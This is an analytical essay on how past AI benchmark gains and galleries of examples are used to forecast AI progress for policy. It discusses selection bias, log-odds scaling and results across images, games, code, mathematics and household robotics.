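# Visualising the deep learning revolution: what past AI gains say about future progress and how far policy can rely on them

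## The argument from past advances to future progress

Much public discussion of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading relies on the same argument. Its proponents compare what AI systems could do several years ago with what they can do now, in images, games, language or science, and suggest that progress will continue. Most of the recent examples come from deep learning, a method in which a program learns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Whether the argument is sound matters to governments because a new law or agency can take years to set up, and AI systems may be very different by then.

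### The argument in use

"Visualizing the deep learning revolution", a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is the first reading in *Case Studies in Public and Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a spring 2024 Harvard Law School course listed jointly with the Harvard Kennedy School. The course brought students together with people who build prominent AI models and had the students look for gaps in the builders' thinking on ethics and policy. The reading list, hosted on the free course-book platform H2O, describes the essay as a set of examples, from a variety of application areas, of a dramatic increase over the past few years in what AI systems can do. It then gives students this question: "Extrapolate these improvements another few years, what will these systems be capable of then?"

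Extrapolation means extending a pattern fitted to past data beyond the last data point. A student who answers the written question on Ngo's essay has already accepted that the improvements form such a pattern and that it will hold for a few more years. The question doesn't ask for counterexamples. The course did require them for another reading, "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton favours scaling up computation over building human ideas about thinking into programs.

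Six years earlier, Brundage, Avin and colleagues had shown policymakers the same kind of series in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They warned of hacking, drone attacks and propaganda that AI might make possible within five years, and addressed their first recommendation to policymakers. To show how fast the technology was moving, they printed four synthetic faces in order, one from a research paper of each year from 2014 to 2017. The early faces are crude, and the latest is nearly indistinguishable from a photograph. All four came from variations on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. They also included a graph of progress on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In about five years, the best systems had gone from classifying around 70% of images correctly to 98%, against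 95% for people. Brundage and colleagues concluded that it would not be surprising if AI systems soon became competent at a wider range of tasks that matter for security.

Two months later, Jack Clark of the AI company OpenAI, one of the 26 people who wrote that report, took the argument to a House subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) said that accuracy in image recognition had risen from about 85% in 2012 to around 98% five years later, and that fake images, audio and video were approaching photorealism. Because these advances used the same basic techniques, many of them public, and ran on widely available hardware, Clark expected progress, if anything, to speed up. Clark also argued that the rate of progress shapes the conditions under which lawmakers make decisions.

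By September, members of the House were asking US intelligence agencies to assess how foreign governments might use deep fakes (realistic video forgeries made with AI). Vanian (2018) noted in Fortune that their fears echoed the February report. The echo is weak evidence that a row of faces persuaded anyone, since deep fakes had been circulating since the year before and lawmakers could see them for themselves.

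Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), by Max Roser, starts with the faces from the same four papers and extends the series to nine images ending in 2022, followed by a section headed "What is next?" By 2017 the faces were already hard to tell from photographs, which left little room for visible improvement. The newest systems in the series draw whatever a written prompt describes, including a Pomeranian on a king's throne. Anyone who had extrapolated from the first four pictures in the obvious way would have predicted better faces rather than this ability to draw from a prompt.

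### Networks, training and benchmarks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the products and passes on a result. To train the network, developers feed in examples, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A large model is trained on billions or trillions of examples. Developers don't write a rule for recognising a face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

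Developers choose the training data and the objective but do not specify the model's abilities, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do, which matters a good deal for forecasting. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, gave the House intelligence committee an example from OpenAI. The company had trained a language model, GPT-2, only to predict the next word in a sentence, but found that it could also summarise articles, answer basic questions and translate, very crudely, between languages.

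Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. According to Roser, PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, took more than 5 million times as much training compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. That is a little over 22 doublings in ten years, or one every five to six months. PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, some forty times more. Forecasters like training compute because they can estimate it for very different systems and plot them all on one axis. However, it is an input to a model and does not directly measure what the model can do.

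Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) repeats a widely cited 2021 definition by Raji and colleagues, which adds that researchers take the data and the metric to *represent* some task or set of abilities. In ImageNet, for example, the data are correctly labelled photographs, the metric is the share that a system labels correctly, and the result is taken to represent the ability to recognise objects. The test photographs have to be separate from the training data, a condition that *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes in its definition of a test set. Otherwise a high score might show only that the system has memorised the answers.

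A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The term has no fixed threshold, so a model that counted as frontier in 2022 may be far behind now.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument goes from examples to policy in five steps:

1. The examples show large gains, and they are representative of what AI systems can do.
2. One can express the gains as a rate, so much improvement per year.
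3. The scores stand for useful ability.
4. The rate will persist.
5. A forecast of capability is a sound basis for policy.

AI-generated faces clearly improved, but they may not be representative of AI progress as a whole. Brundage and colleagues raised this doubt themselves, a few lines after their prediction. They wrote that much of robotics had changed far less over the decade, and that researchers often study a task heavily because it is tractable, so rapid progress on popular tasks is weaker evidence of general progress than it looks. Clark, testifying two months later, warned that AI systems make strange mistakes but did not mention this selection effect.

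Past gains are hard to turn into a rate of progress. No unit measures how much better an AI-generated face from 2017 is than one from 2014. ImageNet accuracy does have a unit, but the rate depends on the starting point. Brundage and colleagues start from around 70% and Clark from 85%, and both describe about five years of progress ending at 98%. The gain is therefore about 28 percentage points in the first account and 13 in the second. The error rate fell about fifteenfold (from 30% to 2%) in the first and about sevenfold (from 15% to 2%) in the second. Roser makes a related point in a footnote, that language understanding seems to have reached human level very quickly partly because researchers began the comparison late. A rate in percentage points also cannot continue for long. At 28 points in five years, the forecast would exceed 100% after about four more months.

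The examples that most clearly show a useful ability tend to be the ones from which it is hardest to calculate a success rate. If the worry is that forged images will deceive people, a generated face that deceives the reader is direct evidence, but one good picture does not show how often the system produces one. A benchmark score is easier to graph, but it measures performance on the test. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software.

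The claim that the rate of progress will persist can rest on the pattern alone or on an explanation of what produces it. Clark attributed the pattern to shared techniques and ordinary hardware. Roser mostly relied on the pattern itself, writing in 2022 that there was no sign of the trends reaching a limit anytime soon. One of Roser's footnotes cites researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, who thought the growth of training compute would most probably fall back to its slower historical pace in the early 2030s. The two statements are compatible, because a trend can show no sign of slowing while people who study its causes expect it to slow within about ten years.

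The argument also has a gap where it moves from progress to policy. Clark told the intelligence committee in 2019 that AI capability typically advances faster than policy responds. This is a reason to look ahead, but it is equally a reason to respond faster. Clark urged a faster response, adding that it depends on knowing what one is responding to. Finding out what AI systems can do today requires measurement rather than a forecast.

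### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw either a weak or a strong conclusion from the same examples. The weak one is that progress will not stop now, and the strong one is that a given ability will arrive by a given date. The weak conclusion requires only that the gains are real and broad and that their causes have not run out, so nobody has to measure a rate of progress. The strong conclusion requires all of the first four premises in fairly precise form. Ngo's readers at Harvard needed the strong conclusion, because they had to say what AI systems would be capable of in a few years.

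Bengio and colleagues accept something close to the weak conclusion and reject the strong one as a general method. They wrote in February 2026 that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, but that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. One reason they give is that a particular ability can jump while overall performance rises smoothly. For example, language models got sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving only gradually as the models grew.

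Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and another author of the 2018 report, has given a bold version of the strong conclusion. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei writes that if the exponential continues, AI will surpass people at practically every task within a few years at most. Amodei concedes that the continuation is not certain, and cites a decade-long track record in its favour. To put the premise of persistence in an if-clause is fair enough, but the date needs more than persistence. Suppose some measure of AI stands at *x* today and doubles every *T* years. It reaches a human-level threshold *X* after

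*t* = *T* × log₂(*X*/*x*)

years. The doubling time can be exactly right and the date still badly wrong, if nobody knows where on the scale human level lies. With a doubling time of six months, placing the threshold a thousand times too low makes the forecast five years too early.

Roser presents a well-known forecast of this kind by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra asked when training compute would match the computation of a human brain, and in 2022 estimated a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2040. Two years earlier, Cotra's plausible scenarios had ranged from 2040 to 2090. Roser notes that how much computation the brain performs is highly uncertain.

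The weak conclusion is far easier to defend, but it gives a government much less information. Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and judged all of them plausible. In the first, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after climbing quickly from 1930 to 1960. Someone who is confident that progress will not stop can rule out that scenario, but this still leaves slower progress, with AI systems that serve as useful assistants; continued rapid progress, with systems that complete many month-long professional tasks; and acceleration, with systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. Policies that suit slower progress would hardly suit acceleration.

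### How long is one interval?

A cautious forecaster might limit forecasts to one interval ahead. That interval could be a single model generation, from today's systems to their immediate successors, or, on a longer reading, a period as long as the observed record, so that three years of data support a forecast for the next three.

Progress one generation ahead can differ greatly from progress a full record-length ahead, as the faces show. The record in the 2018 report runs from 2014 to 2017. One generation ahead means the next notable paper, and the 2018 entry in Roser's series is another face generator, from a team with the same lead author as the 2017 one. A full record-length ahead means 2020, when the entry comes from a different technique, and by 2021 the series has moved on to drawing from written prompts. The Harvard question concerns the longer span, since it extends improvements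 from "the past few years" by "another few years".

In rules from 2007 that Long Now summarises, the forecaster Paul Saffo advised looking back twice as far as one looks forward. By that rule, the four faces, which span three years, support a forecast of eighteen months, and Amodei's decade supports one of five years. The ratio is only a rule of thumb, but it is right to err towards caution, because a small error in an annual growth rate compounds with every year of the forecast. Forecasts of a single generation are safer for the same reason, but less useful to a legislature that needs three years to pass a law and bring it into force.

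## What the examples show, and how they are chosen

The argument's first premise is that the gains in the examples are large and that the examples are representative of what AI systems can do. The record shows large gains in all four areas that people usually cite. Whether the examples are representative depends on how those areas were chosen.

### Images and video

From 2010 to 2017, researchers entered programs in an annual ImageNet contest. Each program made five guesses, from 1,000 categories, about what a new photograph showed, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. The winning error rate in 2011 was 25.8%. A year later Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with 15.3% using AlexNet, which they describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), while the runner-up had 26.2%. By 2017 the winning rate was 2.25%. The usual human figure,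 about 5%, comes from one practised person who labelled 1,500 photographs. A second, less practised person got 12% wrong on a smaller sample, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) by Russakovsky and colleagues.

Image generators never had a public contest of this kind, and the picture series that Brundage and colleagues started and Roser extended has no scores. One measure researchers have commonly used since 2017, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of a batch of real ones, so it evaluates the batch as a whole rather than the single picture chosen for display.

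Video followed. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, made clips several seconds long with matching speech and sound. By late 2026, video generators were also being used inside other systems. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot steered with Cosmos 3, a model that predicts roughly the next two seconds of video and the movements the robot should make.

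### Games

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) trained the same algorithm separately on each of 49 Atari video games, giving it only the screen and the score. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, the algorithm got above 75% on 29 of the games and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. Five years later, *Agent57* (Badia et al., 2020) beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a larger standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

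DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players of the strategy game StarCraft II. The game Diplomacy is harder to reduce to search because seven players negotiate in private messages and can break their promises. Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy in 2022 and averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents.

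The developers trained each of these systems for the game it played, an advantage that the newest game tests remove. In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how efficiently AI systems learn new tasks, announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and on how many actions it needs compared with human testers. On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions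 than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Nobody had run GPT-5.5 with that adapter in May, so the 99.9% has no matching "before" score, and some of the difference between 0.43% and 99.9% comes from the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a set-up can matter, since the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed the same. The rise from 0.43% to 62.7% is the fairer comparison, and even The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which is critical of OpenAI, calls it an enormous jump. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

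### Language and code

GPT-2, the 2019 model that could summarise and translate crudely, was poor at answering factual questions. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) reports that it gave exactly the right answer to 4.1% of a set of questions people had typed into Google.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested models on 164 short programming problems written for the study, running each generated program to see whether it worked. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, solved none of them. Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on code, solved 28.8% at the first attempt. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) set a more realistic task. Models were given real problem reports from open-source projects, and their repairs were checked with each project's own tests. The best model, Claude 2, fixed about 2% of the problems.

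By September 2026 a model could write useful software that nobody had specified. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code while playing games, the model built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened on screen.

No single test covers the whole period, because any test that GPT-2 could take at all is far too easy for Astra, and GPT-2 would score zero on the tests that still challenge Astra. The before-and-after pairs in this area therefore compare different tasks. Indices and time horizons are attempts to make such results comparable. Even without an index, a model that writes working software for an unfamiliar game is clearly well ahead of one that gets 96% of factual questions wrong.

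### Science and mathematics

Every two years the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, pick proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Entrants get only the sequence of amino acids. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median score of 58.9 on the hardest class of proteins. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median of 87 on that class and 92.4 overall, which is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

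At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants aged under 20 write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems earned 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model read the problems in English, kept to the contestants' time limit and earned 35 points, enough for gold. An OpenAI model also earned 35.

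FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 48 research-level problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. It also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

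OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that is not statistically significant and is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. Astra's score of 97.6% means it failed only about one problem. If Epoch AI withholds a similar share of the revised tier, Astra must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too.

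AI systems have also solved problems to which nobody knew the answer, although in 2019 the best-known language model was mostly wrong about simple facts. OpenAI's July post credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release.

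### Eight areas out of twenty

The list so far has the same weakness as any gallery. Somebody assembled it afterwards, from areas already known to have done well.

Suppose that researchers work in 20 areas. Over five years 8 of the areas advance a great deal and 12 barely move. Someone then puts together a presentation and includes the 8. Every example in it is accurate, but the audience sees progress in 8 areas out of 8, when the true share is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The average gain comes out wrong as well. If the 8 areas each rose by 40 points on some test and the other 12 by 5 points, the average in the presentation is 40 points, and the average over all areas is

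(8 × 40 + 12 × 5) / 20 = 19 points.

The presentation would look the same whether 8 or 16 of the 20 areas had advanced, since its maker would pick 8 good ones either way. The audience can't use it to tell whether progress was narrow or broad. Choosing the 8 areas at random would fix this. If only 8 of the 20 had advanced, the chance of drawing all 8 of them would be 1 in 125,970. If 16 had advanced, the chance that all 8 areas drawn were among them would be about 10% (12,870 / 125,970). The same eight examples, if chosen at random, would therefore be strong evidence that progress was broad.

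Selection also affects the forecast. If the eight areas advanced for lasting reasons, their past progress is a fair guide to their own future but not to that of the other twelve. If luck played a large part, it is a poor guide even to their own future. In the extreme case, every area has a 40% chance of advancing in each five-year period, regardless of its past progress, so only about three of the eight would advance again in the next period.

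People who compile examples of AI progress are often open about being selective. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022), a senior vice president at Google, offers "a sampling of some of the exciting applications", covering neuroscience, genetics, medicine, weather and several other areas. The passage on eye disease compares neural networks with human specialists, but the one on robotics lists promising techniques without giving a success rate for any of them.

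The examples also depend on the dates chosen. Dean's golden decade starts around 2011, just as neural networks began to outperform other methods. As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean had hoped that training networks on 64 processors at once would let them solve more interesting problems, but they turned out to need about a million times more computing power. A gallery compiled in 2000 would have included few neural network successes, even though the idea was the same.

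Companies also select from their own results. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the model's scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, points out that in the same tables the model comes fourth on one general index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Its ExploitBench score drops from 100% to 39% on a version of the test rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

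### Tests that somebody fixed in advance

A better check is to have organisers choose the tasks before anyone knows which ones AI systems will master, and then count the results on all of them. The ImageNet contest and the CASP protein-structure contest both did this, so DeepMind did not choose the proteins AlphaFold was tested on. AlexNet and AlphaFold often appear in galleries of AI successes, but they are better evidence than that selection would suggest.

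Mathematics happens to have a list of this kind. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems, long before anyone could have chosen them to make AI look good. Grigori Perelman solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI. The Riemann hypothesis is another. OpenAI has proved half of a third, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. According to Yam News, the other half was still open in late November 2026, as were P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. AI's record on this list is less complete than a gallery of solved problems would suggest, but it is still astonishing for problems chosen as a challenge for a century.

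The best example for household robots is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers run in a detailed simulation of homes. In July, three and a half months before entries closed, BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) set out 100 tasks, the ranking method and the deadline. Under the rules, a task that a team skips scores zero, and nobody may run the same situation repeatedly and submit the best result. The organisers retest the leading entries on situations the teams have not seen.

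Fixing the tasks doesn't remove selection altogether. Designers usually write tests that current systems fail, as ARC Prize did, so scores start low and have plenty of room to rise. People can also choose which test to cite, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could each quote a true figure about the same researcher's robots. Ilia Larchenko took part in two robot contests that ended in the same week of November 2026. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports first place in the RoboEval contest, with 99.3% success over 1,000 unpublished trials per task. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came ninth in the BEHAVIOR Challenge and completed 27.3% of attempts.

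### Household robotics

Robotics, which Brundage and colleagues named as a slow area in 2018, is still behind, although it has started to move quickly.

In 2025 the winner of the first BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of its attempts at 50 household tasks, such as making toast or tidying a room. Half of the 18 teams on BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* completed 1% or less. The 2026 winner completed 48.2%, on 100 tasks and with a tighter time limit. Easier new tasks don't seem to explain the improvement, because results also improved on the original 50. On the public versions of those tasks, He and colleagues report that their system, which came second overall, completed 38.1% of attempts, against 11.2% for the 2025 winner.

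So the success rate on the same tasks more than tripled in a year, but the best entry still fails more than half the time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which describes a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports an overall success rate of 45.4% on the public versions of the tasks, with no successes on 12 of the 100. The official ranking lists the same method at 32.0% on the hidden versions, though the exact configuration may have differed.

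General-purpose models show the contrast between mathematics and robotics most directly. GPT-6 Astra, which saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, solved 153 of 456 standard tests (33.6%) in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), where such models control robots. The next-best model solved 25.0%. Larchenko and colleagues handed 14 household tasks over to Astra. It averaged 0.639 on them, with partial credit, against 0.108 for the robot-control model they had trained. They chose those tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the gap overstates its advantage on household tasks in general.

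All of these contests take place in simulation. For real robots, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, chose six household tasks and rated the best robot for each as of February 2026:

| Task | Stage |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in the lab |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab |
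| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in the lab |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research |

None of the six had reached even pilot deployment. The success rates behind the ratings vary a lot with the task. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. Physical Intelligence, another company, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain found that robots that mainly need to move around, such as delivery robots and underwater inspection vehicles, were already in commercial use. They attribute the difference to how much error the task allows, since a robot can safely be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

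### What a viewer can and cannot learn from pictures

Pictures have advantages over scores. A viewer can judge a generated face without trusting anyone's statistics. Pictures can also show an ability that no benchmark covers yet, as the first images generated from written prompts did.

The examples are much less informative about the typical result, because people who publish one picture have usually seen many. When OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), its most famous sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns, and the company stated in the caption that it had taken ten tries. He and colleagues measured this effect for their robot. Over three ordinary rounds, it completed an average of 40.9% of attempts. Picking the best past result for each task raises this to 55.2%, and picking the best for each individual situation raises it to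 79.5%. A film of the successes in that last selection would be real footage, but it would not show that the robot usually fails.

Whether showing the best samples is misleading depends on the use. A forger can throw away nine bad photographs and publish the tenth, so the best sample is the one to worry about. The best attempt also matters in mathematics with a proof checker, where failed attempts waste only time and money. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. For a robot that carries glasses to the dishwasher, the typical attempt matters, because an attempt that breaks a glass can't be discarded.

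The dates chosen for a series of pictures can also mislead. The error on ImageNet fell by more than 10 percentage points between 2011 and 2012, but by less than one point between 2016 and 2017. Unless the viewer reads the labels, two pictures side by side look like one step whether they are one year apart or five. A series that shows only breakthroughs also leaves out the quiet periods in between, which results from a regularly scheduled contest would include.

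Pictures also don't provide a unit for measuring progress. Once the faces looked real, a statistical measure could still detect improvements that a viewer could hardly see.

Robots make the problem worse, because an image may leave out the most important fact, which is whether a person is controlling the robot. Fortune (2025) noted that when a Wall Street Journal reporter tested 1X's home robot NEO, it performed none of its tasks autonomously. In 2026 Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. The pilot is open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that a person steers each robot from a central location, with some help from AI. A photograph of one wiping the inside of a fridge doesn't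 show this, so the task looks solved.

Viewers can also be too sceptical of a demonstration. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid directed by GPT-6 Astra tidied a kitchen it had never seen and fetched medicine from somewhere out of view, with no extra training for that kitchen. A viewer who had learned to distrust robot videos might wrongly dismiss this one as remotely controlled by a person. But two filmed tasks don't establish how often the robot would succeed at other tasks.

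### What is left after correcting for selection

Selecting only the successes doesn't weaken a claim that AI can do a particular thing. If an AI system produces a correct proof, that proof is correct however many other conjectures AI systems have failed to prove. This is enough for some policy questions, such as whether convincing forgeries are possible.

The large gains on tests with tasks fixed in advance also hold up. DeepMind didn't choose the CASP proteins, and OpenAI couldn't see the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI held back. The BEHAVIOR results are among these gains, so even the area with the weakest results in this comparison improved substantially in a year.

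Breadth is harder to judge, but the evidence for it has become stronger because a single system can now be tested in very different areas. AlphaGo could only play Go and AlphaFold could only predict proteins, so putting them side by side meant choosing the winners from a large number of separate systems. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 62.7% on unfamiliar games and 33.6% on controlling robots. A person can still choose which of Astra's scores to show, but can no longer replace a weak score with a better one from another system. The scores also suggest how uneven Astra's abilities are.

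A gallery of examples does not support conclusions about AI as a whole, such as the share of areas that are advancing or the size of the average gain. A legislator can avoid this problem by starting from the ability that matters for the law in question and looking up its record. For a law on household robots, a legislator would start with the 48.2% result in simulation and the fact that a person still steers each cleaning robot in San Francisco.

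## How scores are turned into a rate of progress

Household robots' success rate on the same 50 simulated tasks rose from 11.2% to 38.1% in a year. The argument's second premise is that gains like this amount to a rate that a forecaster can carry forward. But a forecaster who assumes a constant pace could project the next year in at least three ways, depending on what they hold constant. Adding another 26.9 percentage points gives 65%. Multiplying by 3.4 again gives 130%, which is impossible. Repeating the change in log-odds, a scale without the ceiling that percentages have, gives 75%.

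### Why percentages mislead

A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the model is improving. Suppose a benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few hard ones, and a model solves everything up to a certain level of difficulty. If that level rises steadily, the score climbs slowly through the easy tasks, quickly through the medium ones, and slowly again through the hard ones. Someone who sees only the last stretch could wrongly conclude that the model has stopped improving.

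Log-odds remove much of this distortion. If a model succeeds at a share *p* of the tasks, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. Higher rates have positive log-odds and lower rates have negative log-odds, with no limit in either direction.

| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
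|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| 4% | 0.042 | −3.18 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, and going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. These gains are nearly equal because each step roughly doubles the odds. On an ordinary percentage chart, the rise from 10% to 20% looks five times as large as the rise from 2% to 4%. Log-odds seem closer to what people care about. A model whose failure rate falls from 10% to 5% needs correcting half as often, although its score rises by only 5 percentage points.

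A model that improves at a constant pace in log-odds can appear to speed up and then stall. Suppose it starts at 2% and gains one unit of log-odds a year. Its scores over the next seven years are about 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75%, 89% and 96%. It gains 24 percentage points in the fourth year and only 7 in the seventh.

Log-odds also bring the two accounts of ImageNet closer together. Brundage and colleagues described a gain of 28 percentage points and Clark described one of 13, but in log-odds the gains were 3.0 and 2.2. After another four months, the faster rate would take the score past 100% if measured in percentage points, but to 98.4% if measured in log-odds.

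However, equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability only if the difficulty of the tasks is spread out in roughly the right way, and the scores of one model are not enough to check this. Guessing and errors in the answer key also distort the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25%, the same log-odds as a model that has mastered a quarter of the material. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves everything correctly gets 97%, and its log-odds stay at 3.5 however much better it becomes.

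### When a benchmark saturates

Once a benchmark is saturated, converting its scores to log-odds can't help us distinguish the best systems. On a test of 48 problems, like the original FrontierMath Tier 4, going from 24 correct answers to 25 raises the log-odds by 0.08, but going from 46 to 47 raises them by 0.71, as much as a rise from 2% to 4%. One lucky answer near the top therefore looks like a big advance, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

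Test designers respond by writing harder tests, but each test covers only a short period (FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted fourteen months), and a unit of log-odds on one test need not match a unit on another. Calculating a rate over several years therefore requires some way of joining the tests' records.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines scores from different benchmarks using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams. An examiner can compare two students who sat different exams, provided enough other students sat both. The index treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

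Each model *m* gets an ability, *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty, *D*ᵦ, and a slope, *α*ᵦ, which describes how sharply scores on it rise with ability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)))

which is the same as saying that the log-odds of the score equal *α*ᵦ × (*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Nobody knows any of these numbers beforehand. A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones.

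In an invented example, an old test and a new one are placed on the same scale. Both have a slope of 0.1, but the old test has a difficulty of 100 and the new one has a difficulty of 140.

| Model's ability | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 120 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 99.3% | 73% |

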